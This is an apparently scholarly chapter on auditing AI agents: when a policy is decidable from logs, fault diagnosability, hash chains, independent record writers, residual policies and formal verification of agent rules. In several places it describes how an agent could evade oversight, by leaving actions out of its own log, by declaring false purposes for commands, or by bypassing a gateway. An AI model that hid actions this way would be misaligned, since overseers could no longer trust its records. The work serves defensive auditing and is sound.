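Nian and colleagues state their general result about missing fields precisely. Let π be a policy and F the set of fields required to decide it. Let S be the set of steps in the run whose recorded fields could help decide π, including approvals as well as refunds, and suppose S is not empty. If some field in F is missing from the records of every step in S, then π is undecidable from the log.

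A policy is decidable from a log if the log yields a verdict of comply or violate. Nian and colleagues take this to require that the fields recovered from all the steps in S together include every field in F. So if a field in F is missing from the records of every step in S, it can't be recovered, and the policy is undecidable from the log.

For C-204, F includes the approved amount, and S consists of the approval and the refund.

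This proof depends mostly on how a required field is defined. If F is a fixed list for each policy, the proposition is too strong. For example, suppose the shop doesn't log approved amounts, and the agent refunds 250 on a case that nobody has approved. If the list of approvals is complete, the verdict should still be violate, because there is no approval whose amount could matter.

Comparing possible runs avoids this problem. Suppose two runs would leave the same log, but one complies with the policy and the other violates it. A verifier that works only from the log has to return the same verdict for both. Either "comply" or "violate" would be wrong for one of them, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". For C-204, the two runs are the one in which the staff member approved 250 and the one in which they approved 200. The case without any approval has no such pair, so the verifier can decide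 it despite the missing field.

Bollig defines an observer's knowledge in the same way. The observer knows that a property holds if it holds in every run that matches the observations. This definition also covers cases where another entry makes up for a missing field. In one of his examples, the observer can't see errors, but a visible signal always appears two steps after an error and never otherwise, so the signal proves that an error occurred. In another system, the observer sees the same thing with or without an error and can never tell whether one occurred. Similarly, if the shop's software sends a "partial approval" notice always and only when staff approve less than the customer claimed, an auditor who finds that notice in the log can conclude that the refund of 250 violated the policy.

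The proposition is most useful before the agent runs. For each policy, the operator can list the predicates in its formula and the fields that the labelling function reads for each predicate, then compare the list with the schema. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of policies that are decidable from the log. If four of a shop's ten policies are undecidable only because the log lacks the approved amount, adding that field raises the share from 60% to 100%.

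Their proposition covers only structural policies, which a machine can check from fields. They give "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an example of a policy outside this class. A programmer could still write a predicate called "identifies the customer" that searches for names and email addresses. The monitor would then return verdicts, but it would miss a message that identifies the customer by job title and home town.

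### Do predicates mean what their names say?

The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised this kind of naming in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. AI researchers were giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which made it easy to believe the programs understood things and had goals. McDermott called these names *wishful mnemonics*. He suggested that a researcher rename the UNDERSTAND procedure G0034 and see whether anyone still believed it understood something.

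An auditor can also replace the name "a person approves the case" with a neutral label, Q17, to see what the predicate actually checks. It checks only that the event type is "approve" and that the user ID is in the staff table, so a script running under a staff member's ID would pass.

Renaming a predicate makes people read its definition, but it doesn't reveal the cases where the definition fails. In *CogRSI*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases systematically, although they studied rules for reasoning about stories, not audit predicates. In their system, a language model answers questions about what the characters in a story know or believe. It also writes short rules to guide its answers, and the system keeps each rule that raises accuracy by a set margin. The researchers then asked whether the rules were true.

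Two language models that had not written the rules translated each rule into code, with one function to determine whether the rule applied to a question and another to return the rule's answer. Zheng and colleagues ran this code on 6,000 small constructed worlds in which characters leave the room, fall asleep, move objects, peek into containers and whisper to each other, sometimes falsely. The correct answers to about 85,000 questions came from a formal model of who saw or heard what. A rule counted as invalid if, on at least one question, both translations gave the same answer and the formal model gave a different one. It counted as valid if there was no such question and the translations agreed at least 80% of the time.

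Of 573 rules, 286 were invalid, 44 were valid, 84 were ambiguous because the translations disagreed too often, and 159 almost never applied. Zheng and colleagues report that 86.7% of the rules were invalid, but this counts only the 330 judged valid or invalid; about half of all 573 were invalid. In the original run, one translator hit its output limit on 253 rules, so Zheng and colleagues translated those again with a higher limit. The original run had found 165 invalid and 29 valid rules, or 85% invalid by the same measure, so the main result didn't depend on the change.

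One rule the system kept concerns whether character A believes that character B knows about an event. Under this rule, A believes it if B was present. When B was in the room but asleep, the formal model returned no, but both translations returned yes because the rule treats being present as seeing what happened. The stories used to measure accuracy never included a sleeping character, so this mistake could not lower the rule's accuracy score. The rule came from a version of the system that also tested rules on 96 pairs of stories, each pair differing in one fact about who could see what. Some of those pairs include a sleeping character, but none includes a question about what one character believes about another's knowledge, so the rule passed. Of the 286 invalid rules, 116 fail only in situations that the accuracy stories never contain. Accuracy could not be used to separate valid rules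 from invalid ones, because both had almost the same average effect on it.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. A single counterexample among thousands of questions makes a rule invalid, and many of the rules still helped the model. When Zheng and colleagues gave the model stories built from the counterexamples, following the rule turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 8.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for random stories. Both translators can also misread a rule in the same way. For example, the rule about presence in the paper's appendix ends with "unless A has specific reason to doubt B's perception". That exception arguably gives the right answer when A can see that B is asleep, but the translations missed it.

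The method also applies to labelling functions. The shop could have two programmers separately implement the written definition of "a person approves this amount on this case", then run both versions on constructed cases: a manager approves part of the claim, a manager approves and then withdraws the approval, a script uses a manager's ID, or the approval comes after the refund. If the two versions disagree, the definition is ambiguous. If they agree on an answer that the policy's owner rejects, the definition doesn't mean what its name suggests. Someone still has to think of the awkward cases, since a test set with no partial approvals would have missed the problem with C-204.

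Some predicates depend on the agent's purpose, which a labelling function can't determine from the action. For example, a coding agent may run the same test command to check whether a suspected bug exists or to confirm that finished work passes. One design therefore requires the agent to declare the type of each act before the command runs, choosing from a closed list of seven: collecting information, changing something permanently, testing a hypothesis, verifying finished work, setting up, reverting a change, and cleaning up its own temporary files. The agent must also give a reason in free text, and the tool rejects any command missing either.

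A closed list of purposes lets a formula use each declared purpose as a predicate, as in the rule "a person approves every permanent change before it runs". The list also lets the tool partly check the declarations. If the agent declares that it is collecting information but the command deletes a file, the tool can refuse to run the command. Similarly, a declaration that the agent is reverting its change to a file is false if the agent never changed that file.

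This check can show that some declarations are false, but passing it doesn't prove a declaration true. A command that runs a script may look harmless even if the script deletes files, because the deletion doesn't appear in the command. Simple pattern matching can also flag harmless commands, such as a search for text containing the word "delete". If the agent says it is verifying finished work when it is testing a guess, nothing in the command contradicts it. An auditor can rely on the predicate "the agent declared this act a verification", but should not shorten its name to "the agent verified its work".

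## What stays undecidable when records are missing or self-written

The refund of 250 on C-204 was undecidable without the approved amount, because approvals of 250 and 200 would leave the same log. A verifier can settle any question about a run from its log only if the answer is the same for every possible run that leaves that log, since the verifier has to return one verdict for all of them.

Zhao proves a version of this *same-log condition* for claims about AI agents. A better verifier can't overcome it, and neither can replay, which starts from the same recorded inputs. An auditor can sometimes still reach a verdict by ruling out one of the two runs. Suppose the shop's software never accepts an approval for less than the customer claimed. Then the run with an approval of 200 can't happen, and the same log supports a verdict of comply. However, the auditor now needs evidence from outside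 the log that the software works this way.

### Faults that leave no entry

Sampath and co-authors studied a form of this condition in 1995 for systems that change state through separate events. An observer can't see a fault directly and has to infer it from visible events. The system is *diagnosable* if, for some fixed number D, the observer always knows about a fault within D steps of its occurrence.

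Bollig writes this as G (fault → X^D K P fault). G means "always", P means "once in the past", and X^D means "D steps later". K means that the observer knows a statement because it holds in every run with the same observations. Bollig proves that the formula fails exactly when two runs look the same to the observer until D steps after a fault in one of them, and the other has had no fault by then. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) defines a system as not diagnosable if such a pair exists for every D.

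For example, suppose the refund agent loads the fraud list before each claim, but the load sometimes fails without an error message. The agent then searches an empty list and records "no flag".

| Claim | Run without a fault | Run with a fault | Log entry in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | List loads; customer is not on it | List loads; customer is not on it | No flag; R3 fires; refund |
| Second | List loads; customer is not on it | List fails to load; customer is on it | No flag; R3 fires; refund |
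| All later claims | List loads; customer is not on it | List loads; customer is not on it | No flag; R3 fires; refund |

*Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015) describes a general pattern in which two infinite runs have the same visible events but only one contains a fault. Waiting for more log entries therefore never shows which run occurred.

The shop could fix this by having the software write a "list reloaded" entry two claims after every failure, and never otherwise. The fault would then be diagnosable with D = 2. If a technician always writes the entry instead, but with no limit on the delay, an auditor eventually learns of every failure, but no fixed D works. A log that ends on 31 March without a "list reloaded" entry then doesn't rule out a failure in March.

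An operator can check a log design for this problem before the agent runs. According to Bollig, a program can decide whether a given D works, and its running time grows only polynomially with D and the size of a finite model of the system. The model has to include the fault, so the check will pass if nobody thought of a silent loading failure.

Splitting the records between several parties creates a further problem. Suppose the shop and its payment provider keep separate logs, and every failure sets off an alarm one step later in only one of them. Whoever finds an alarm knows that a failure occurred. If neither log contains an alarm, an auditor with both logs can rule out a failure, but neither party can do so from its own log, because the alarm might be in the other one.

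### Returning the part that is still open

An "undecidable" verdict is more useful when it lists what is missing. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) gives a procedure that checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest as a *residual policy*.

One auditing procedure treats a log as assigning true, false or unknown to each basic statement in the policy. A statement can be unknown for four reasons: it needs human judgement, it concerns the future, another site holds the record, or the log lacks some past moments altogether. The procedure replaces each known statement with true or false and leaves the unknown ones in place.

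A policy about "every message" is harder to check because there are infinitely many possible messages. Garg and colleagues require such a policy to include a condition, such as "every message the hospital sent", that limits it to cases a program can list from the log. The procedure checks each listed case, then adds a clause that applies the policy to cases that appear later.

In their example, when patients ask for their own medical records, someone in the records department must answer at the earliest feasible time and within 30 days. Alice asks on day 3. The first pass returns the obligations to answer Alice by day 33 and to follow the policy for any other request. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends her a message. A second pass confirms his role and the date, but leaves a person to judge whether the message contains Alice's record and whether it was infeasible to answer on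 days 3 and 7, the earlier moments in the log. If either condition fails, another answer by day 33 could still satisfy the policy.

For C-204, the residual policy would be the single statement that the approval at 14:20 was for 250, so the auditor would know whom to ask and what to ask.

Garg and colleagues prove that the procedure always finishes, that the residual policy contains only statements the log leaves unknown, and that it agrees with the original policy however the log grows. These guarantees assume that new information can fill in an unknown but never reverse a known value, so they don't cover a log with false entries.

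The procedure can also leave a statement undecided when the missing value could not change the answer. It looks up each basic statement separately, so when the approved amount is unknown, "the approved amount was 250 or it was not" stays in the residual policy. A verifier that compares whole runs would return comply, because the statement is true in every run.

Garg and colleagues designed the procedure with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, in mind. They estimate that a program could settle every basic statement in 17 of the law's 84 clauses on sending information, and at least 80% of the basic statements in another 24. In the other 43 clauses, people would have to judge more than a fifth of the statements.

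### What a hash chain can reveal

A log can also mislead because of who wrote it and who keeps it. The refund agent writes its own log, and the shop stores it. An auditor has to ask whether the log has *integrity*, meaning nobody has altered the entries since the agent wrote them, and *completeness*, meaning every relevant event has an entry.

Hash chains protect integrity. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and finding two texts with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The chain works like this:

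1. The agent writes entry 1 and computes its fingerprint, h1.
2. It writes entry 2 and computes h2 from entry 2 and h1 together.
3. It writes entry 3 and computes h3 from entry 3 and h2, and so on.
4. An auditor later recomputes the fingerprints in order and compares them with the stored ones.

If someone changes an approved amount in entry 2 from 200 to 250, the h2 that the auditor recomputes won't match the stored one. They could hide the change by also replacing h2 and every later fingerprint, which requires no secret. The shop can guard against this by giving the latest fingerprint to an outside party every evening, as a *checkpoint*. A digital signature shows who issued the entries, but a shop that holds the signing key can also sign a rewritten chain.

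| What happened | Chain alone reveals it? | Chain with an outside checkpoint? | Separate record by another party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited an old entry and left the fingerprints | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it covers the same facts |
| The shop edited an old entry and rebuilt the chain | No | Yes, if the checkpoint is later than the entry | Yes, if it covers the same facts |
| The shop removed the last entries | No | Yes, if the checkpoint covers them | Yes, if it covers those events |
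| The agent never wrote an entry for a refund | No | No | Yes, if it covers refunds |

The chain doesn't reveal the missing refund because each fingerprint depends only on the entries the agent wrote. If the agent pays a refund on 18 March and writes nothing, the chain is identical to that of a run without the refund. By the same-log condition, no verifier can tell the two runs apart from the chain, however strong the hash function is. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the agent can give the next number to the next entry it writes, leaving no gap.

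Zhao cites a 2026 experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

### Claims that need a second writer

Zhao's definition of an auditable claim fixes the policy, scope, records and decision rule in advance, and requires that the records be obtainable from named writers. Agents often write the records of their own approvals, so an auditor has to know who wrote each record.

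The chapter gives three conditions for a verdict of comply and proves them in an explicit model. In this model, the agent and the team that runs it write their own records, which may leave out actions but never include one that the agent didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway, is outside their control and accurately records whatever passes through it. If an independent writer records an approval from someone's account, the model assumes that person gave it.

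- *Coverage.* The evidence has to rule out an unrecorded violation. If the agent could have committed one without changing the independent records, no sound verifier can return comply.
- *Authorization.* If the policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, the independent records have to show an approval that covers those details, such as the recipient of an email.
- *Completeness beyond integrity.* Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints on the agent's own entries can't replace coverage.

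The proofs use the same-log condition. The proof for coverage starts with any compliant run and adds a violation that the agent leaves out of its log. If the violation also leaves the independent records unchanged, the verifier sees the same records for both runs.

A verdict of violate doesn't require full coverage, because one proven violation is enough.

Zhao applies the conditions to the March claim about external emails with attachments. The chapter calls the permission that policy P-7 requires for each email a *grant*. The agent keeps a log, the server that issues grants keeps another, and the mail gateway records every delivery. The chapter works through five states of the evidence:

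- **Only the agent's configuration.** It lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. It doesn't record any emails, so the March claim is undecidable.
- **Three matching records.** For one email on 4 March, the server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and attachment match in all three logs. This email complies, but the claim still depends on the others.
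- **A confirmation without a grant.** On 6 March the agent emailed a press address after a user apparently clicked "confirm" in its chat interface. The server's log has no grant for this email. If that log is complete, the email violates P-7 and so does the March claim.
- **A lost log.** The agent's entry for another email names no grant, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. The email is undecidable, because a grant may have existed.
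- **An extra email.** The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. This email is also undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

The independent writers here are other teams at the same firm. That is enough for an auditor who distrusts only the team running the agent, but one who distrusts the whole firm would have no independent record. The shop is better placed to establish coverage because its bank records every payment, regardless of what the agent writes. But the bank's records don't show who approved a refund, so they can't satisfy the authorization condition.

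Zhao constructed the emails and logs for teaching and hasn't tested the method on a real agent. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a gateway helps only if the agent can't bypass it.

### Asking the agent to justify itself

An audit can also put the burden of missing records on the agent. *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which agents share data without an advance check on whether they follow the rules. An authority that observes an action can later demand a justification. Agents choose which actions to log, and they use the logged facts to build a formal proof that the policy allowed what they did, which a program then checks.

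In one example, people over 21 may drink alcohol if they pay $10. Alice logs her payment, then logs the drink with a certified statement of her age and a reference to the payment. If she had paid without logging it, she couldn't have justified the drink.

This audit tests whether Alice can show that she complied. The authority can settle that narrower question even when the records leave it undecidable whether she did comply. Because C-204 doesn't record the amount, the refund agent would fail such an audit even if the staff member had approved the full 250. An operator who knows this has a reason to keep better logs, but an auditor shouldn't report the failure as a violation of the refund policy.

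The authority still needs its own way of learning what happened, because it cannot ask the agent to justify a refund it doesn't know about. Cederquist and colleagues accept this limit and note that audits become more accurate as the authority observes more.

### Five dimensions and what they cost

Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, each with its own measures.

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | Example of a measure |
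|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, in the record |
| Policy checkability | Can the record decide compliance? | Share of policies it can decide |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility |
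| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained, signed |

Lifecycle coverage matters when an agent tries again after a refusal. Suppose a policy check blocks an email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. A log of only the final email would omit the blocked attempt. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that agents may need to mark the start and end of each phase.

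A signed log reaches the top level of the integrity scale even if the agent left out half its actions, so the score doesn't measure completeness.

Nian and colleagues measure how much better record-keeping slows an agent, using Aegis, a program that sits between the agent's decision and the tool that carries it out. Aegis checks each proposed action against the policies, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions.

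They compare the delay with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond, but a rule-based agent can decide much faster, so the same delay would take up a larger share of its time. At the median delay, 10,000 refunds in sequence would take an extra 83 seconds. A shop could easily accept that, but a high-speed trading system might not accept the same delay per action. If someone other than the agent's team runs Aegis, it can also be the second writer for every action that passes through it.

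Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. Their method hides a statistical signal in the words each language model generates. An auditor with the right key can then estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) correctly.

The method did much worse when the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. It scored 21.5% to 24.5%, while the methods they compared it with scored 0% to 4.2%. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that this measure requires more than picking the right agent once.

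The method requires someone to add the signal before the agents run. It works only on text from language models, so it would recover nothing from the refund agent, which generates no text. When it works, it shows only who probably wrote a passage, and Nian and colleagues say it can't check policies or repair altered records. They built both tools and haven't yet used them for a complete audit of a deployed system.

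### Article 12 and the draft standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products in Annex I. A 2026 amendment set these dates.

Many rule-based agents may fall outside the duty. A refund agent, for example, is unlikely to count as high-risk. Recital 12 of the Act also says that the definition of an AI system should not cover systems that run only on rules defined by people. That exception is harder to justify for an agent whose rules came from a language model.

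Where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. An operator could therefore record events automatically, as the article requires, and still have a log that leaves the important questions undecidable.

Technical standards could fill this gap, but as of late September 2026 the relevant ones were still drafts. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had been at a final-draft stage since 28 August, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao could not read either text. Zhao does review two drafts from NIST, the American standards institute, but neither sets logging requirements. NIST AI 300-1, from July 2026, covers the documentation of models and datasets and leaves whole systems to later work. NIST AI 200-2, from August, covers evaluation.

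An IETF working-group draft on managing AI agents' identities requires tamper-evident audit records and says that a confirmation in an agent's own interface doesn't by itself count as authorization. It also lists seven minimum fields for each record, including the action the agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. An agent's log could meet that minimum and still not show where an email went, so an auditor would need another record to check the email against P-7.

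## Checking the rules themselves

A verifier that works from the log could judge C-204 only after the agent had paid out 250. But the mistake, that R0 accepts any approval, was there before the customer had claimed anything. Because the rules are explicit, an auditor can also check them directly, including for inputs that haven't yet appeared in any run.

### Conflicts, overlaps and gaps

ONCOCIN was a rule-based system that advised physicians at Stanford on treating cancer patients in experimental protocols. While its builders were still writing the rules, they used a second program to look for faults in them. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, define four kinds:

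- *Conflict*: two rules succeed in the same situation and give conflicting results.
- *Redundancy*: two rules succeed in the same situation and give the same result.
- *Subsumption*: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other succeeds whenever it does.
- *Missing rule*: a situation requires a result, but no rule provides one.

The checker takes all the rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. It finds every condition these rules test, lists all the combinations of values, and works out which rules succeed for each. It doesn't need patient data or a running copy of ONCOCIN.

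Their main example is the dose of the drug Cytoxan, which depends on three conditions.

| Blood counts allow a full dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after radiation? | Rules that succeed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80; default 76 | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67 | Redundancy |
| Yes | Yes | No | Default 76 | None |
| No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
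| Yes | No | Yes | 82; default 76 | None |
| No | No | Yes | 600 and 69 | Conflict |
| Yes | No | No | Default 76 | None |
| No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

ONCOCIN tries a default only when all the normal rules have failed, so rule 76 doesn't conflict with rule 80. Rules 600 and 69 do conflict. Both start from the previous dose, up to a maximum of 250 mg per square metre, but only rule 69 then lowers it because of the patient's poor blood counts. ONCOCIN stops at the first normal rule that succeeds, so the patient's dose would depend on which of the two it tried first.

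Conflict is the only one of the three kinds of overlap that is certain to be an error. Redundant rules make a system that adds up evidence count the same evidence twice, but in a system that stops at the first success they do no harm until someone edits one and forgets the other. A missing rule may also be for a situation that can't occur. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the 1984 version of the same work, gives the example of a pregnant man. The checker therefore only lists possible errors, and an expert decides which ones are real. In practice, it found gaps that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and most of the conflicts and redundancies came from rules filed under the wrong context.

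The refund rules test five yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 32 ways. R4 has no condition, so every combination has a rule. In 15 of the 32, one rule that refunds and another that escalates both succeed. Rule order settles all 15. An approval wins in the 12 that involve R0, and escalation wins in the three that involve only R3. An auditor could review these 15 combinations with the policy's owner to check that the order is right. However, this review wouldn't reveal the mistake behind C-204, because none of the five conditions involves the approved amount.

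Later programs checked for more faults of this kind. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) describes CHECK, a program for Lockheed's expert systems that also finds circular rules, such as one that infers A from B and another that infers B from A. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, a later paper on the same program, adds unnecessary conditions to the list of faults.

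Simple checks are useful again now that language models write rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn written airline and retail policies into rules that block an agent's tool calls. They found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. One rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. Yu and colleagues detected all the structural defects by comparing the rules with the tool descriptions and two fixed tables, without a solver or a language model.

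### Proving a property by hand

To find the mistake behind C-204, an auditor has to compare the rules with the policy. An *SMT solver*, such as the widely used Z3, can do this. It takes a set of constraints on numbers and true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy them all.

The auditor gives the solver the program, written as constraints, and the negation of the property. If no values satisfy both, no input can break the property, so the property is proved. Any values that do satisfy both are a counterexample.

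The refund rules are short enough to check by hand. The property to check is that whenever the agent refunds more than 200, a person has approved that amount. Let p mean that the case has an approval, f that the account has a flag, and r that there is a receipt. Let a be the claimed amount, b the approved amount, and d the number of days since purchase.

1. *The program.* The agent refunds in exactly two cases. Either p is true and R0 fires, or R0, R1 and R2 all fail and R3 fires, which requires not p, not f, a ≤ 200, r and d ≤ 30.
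2. *The negated property.* The agent refunds, a > 200, and it is not the case that both p and b = a hold.
3. *Refunds through R3.* These need a ≤ 200, which contradicts a > 200.
4. *Refunds through R0.* Here p is true, so the negated property requires that b differ from a. The values a = 250 and b = 200 satisfy everything.

The property is false. The counterexample is the situation in C-204, which an auditor could have found before the agent handled any claims.

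Suppose the shop changes R0 to "If a person has approved this amount, refund." Refunds through R0 now require b = a, which contradicts the requirement that b differ from a. Refunds through R3 still require a ≤ 200. Neither rule can therefore violate the property, so it holds for every amount and date. No number of test claims could establish that. The proof assumes that the approval field is accurate.

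*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) uses the same method for AI agents that make cryptocurrency transactions. Before a transaction goes through, a solver checks the agent's loss limits over a range of possible prices. If the loss could exceed a limit, the solver returns the prices and the loss, such as $3,458 at a particular pair of prices. A hand-written check of the extreme prices would also be enough for the policy in the paper, but someone would have to rework the cases whenever the policy changed.

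Solvers have practical limits. *Formal Verification of Spacecraft Control Programs Using a Metalanguage for State Transformers* (2018) reports that proofs about programs of several hundred instructions took 10 to 15 minutes, but analysing a single multiplication could take half an hour if the solver had to factor a 64-bit number. The refund rules only compare numbers, so they are easy by this standard.

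### An audit of 174 steel-rolling programs

Siboni and colleagues used Z3 to audit steel-rolling programs written by a language model. In hot rolling, a slab of steel passes between rollers several times until it reaches a target thickness. Before each pass, the program chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. A simulated run ends when the slab reaches its target or after 25 passes. The audit covered 174 programs: 18 from the search that produced the highest-scoring program and 156 from a separate set of searches.

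The audit has five layers:

1. *Structural checks.* A tool applies 29 checks to the code without running it. They look for problems such as forbidden imports, missing return values and divisions that might be by zero.
2. *Interval analysis.* The tool works out the range of each result from the ranges of the inputs. For example, a thickness of 5 to 110 mm minus a target of 5 to 15 mm gives a result between −10 and 105 mm.
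3. *Specifications.* Eleven formal requirements state how a rolling program should behave.
4. *Proof.* The tool translates the code into constraints, and Z3 tries to prove the specifications.
5. *Property-based testing.* The tool runs the program on 200 random inputs and seven chosen edge cases, and checks the specifications that Z3 couldn't settle.

| Specifications | Requirements | How the tool checks them |
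|---|---|---|
| Safety (3) | A pass never takes the slab below its target, exceeds the mill's limit or has a negative reduction | Proof |
| Monotonicity (3) | A thicker slab gets at least as large a reduction; finer grain leads to a longer wait; higher force leads to a lower speed | Proof where possible, otherwise tests |
| Responsiveness (3) | The reduction, waiting time and speed each change with the relevant inputs | Tests |
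| Consistency (2) | The same input always gives the same output; small changes in input don't cause jumps | Tests |

To check monotonicity, the tool translates the program twice and gives both copies the same inputs except for one, such as slab thickness. Z3 then looks for a case where the thicker slab gets the smaller reduction.

Z3 proved all three safety specifications for all 174 programs. It proved the requirement about grain and waiting time for 98 programs and settled the one about force and speed for 47. In the tests, 7% of the programs sometimes gave a thicker slab a smaller reduction. The structural checks found unguarded divisions in 45% of them. The tool classed all these findings as warnings, and a full audit took at most a quarter of a second per program.

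The safety result is weaker than it sounds. Before each pass, the simulator gives the program a *mask*, a list of the reductions it may choose. No reduction on the list exceeds any of three limits: the mill's limit, 70% of the slab's thickness, and the amount still to be removed. Z3 proves that every reduction on the list is safe. In effect, the proof is the same for all 174 programs, because it shows that any program that chooses from the list is safe. The audit only tests, on the 207 inputs, whether a particular program always does so.

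The proofs also apply only when the program doesn't crash and its inputs are within the stated ranges. The mill's limit, for example, has to be between 20 and 50 mm. When Siboni and colleagues set it to 60 mm, some of the programs read past the end of the list and crashed.

### A safe program that stopped rolling

Siboni and colleagues also ran the programs on 42 cases outside the conditions used in the search, including thicker slabs, thinner targets and mills with different limits. The highest-scoring program stalled on five of them because it kept outputting reductions of less than 1 mm, which the simulator treats as zero.

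Two nearly identical slabs show how this happens. Both have a target of 5 mm, and the mill's limit is 20 mm.

| Slab thickness | Still to remove | Largest reduction in the mask | Program's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.00 mm | 2.00 mm | 2.0 mm | 2.0 mm |
| 7.05 mm | 2.05 mm | 2.0 mm | 0.7 mm |

The program has a finishing branch for slabs close to their target. Based on the two requests, this branch seems to run only when a single allowed pass can remove all the remaining excess. At 7.00 mm, one pass is enough and the slab reaches its target. At 7.05 mm, the pass would fall 0.05 mm short because reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm.

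The program therefore skips the finishing branch and calculates the reduction from the strain, a measure of how much the steel deforms. The reduction is thickness × (1 − e^−strain). In the published excerpt, the strain is 0.1 once the steel's grain is fine enough. This gives 7.05 × 0.095 = 0.67 mm, which rounds to 0.7 mm. That is below 1 mm, so the slab stays at 7.05 mm. As long as the grain stays fine enough, the program will keep requesting 0.7 mm until the run ends at 25 passes.

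In the stalled runs, the margin was only a floating-point error. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 typically gives 0.30000000000000004. Similarly, a slab that should have exactly 2 mm left can appear to have slightly more. The program then skips the finishing branch, just as it does at 7.05 mm.

At a strain of 0.1, the request drops below 1 mm for any slab thinner than about 10 mm. The stalls are therefore a likely reason for the program's poor results on the six cases with targets of 2 to 4 mm. Its average score on those cases was −17.2, compared with 33.1 for a simple handwritten program.

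The stalled program satisfied all three safety specifications because a request for 0.7 mm doesn't take the slab below its target, exceed the mill's limit or go below zero. A program that always requested 0 mm would satisfy them too, and none of the 11 specifications required progress.

The corrected refund agent has the same weakness. If a staff member approves 200 on a claim for 250, the new R0 doesn't match, so R2 escalates the case again. This repeats for as long as the staff member approves 200, so the customer gets no money, although the agent never pays an unapproved amount.

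Siboni and colleagues suggest adding a progress specification that requires the program to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass. The request at 7.05 mm violates this specification. They write that the tool could check it using the mask, as it does for the safety specifications. But the mask also allows 0.7 mm, so a proof would have to establish which reduction the program chooses. The tool couldn't translate the code that makes this choice for any of the 174 programs.

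The random tests could easily miss the stall too. If the excerpt is accurate, the stall occurs only when the slab is thinner than about 10 mm and the grain size is at or below its target. With inputs drawn evenly from the stated ranges, fewer than one in 1,000 would meet both conditions, so a set of 200 would probably include no such case.

The progress specification also doesn't guarantee that a run finishes in time. A program that removed 1 mm per pass would need 90 passes to take a slab from 100 mm to 10 mm, but the limit is 25.

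In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) imposed a progress requirement on programs while a language model was still writing them. The programs estimate how far a state is from the goal. A simple search always moves to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate, and gets stuck if there is none. The requirement is that every non-goal state the search can reach has such a neighbour. Because the estimates keep falling and the number of states is finite, the search must then reach the goal.

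A checker looks for a state that breaks this property and gives that state to the language model, which writes a new program. In 30 runs across ten planning problems, the model needed an average of 3.4 programs per run, while an earlier method always generated 25. The final programs had the property on nearly all of the larger test problems. These results are strong evidence of progress but not a proof, because the checker covers only particular problems and passes a program on a training problem if it finds no counterexample within 30 seconds.

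### Mistakes in the audit tool

Auditing 174 programs also exposed five defects in the audit tool, which Siboni and colleagues fixed before reporting their results. Two were errors in the masks used for testing, and each led to false findings against 11 programs. Two more made parts of the tool crash. The fifth was in the translator that prepares programs for Z3, and it produced false proofs.

When the translator couldn't read a new value for a variable, it kept the old one. It also skipped any "if" statement whose condition it couldn't read, along with any return statement inside. The highest-scoring program uses the mask to choose its reduction, but the translator couldn't read that code, so Z3 received a program that always requested 0 mm. Z3 proved the monotonicity specification for this program because it never gives a thicker slab a smaller reduction.

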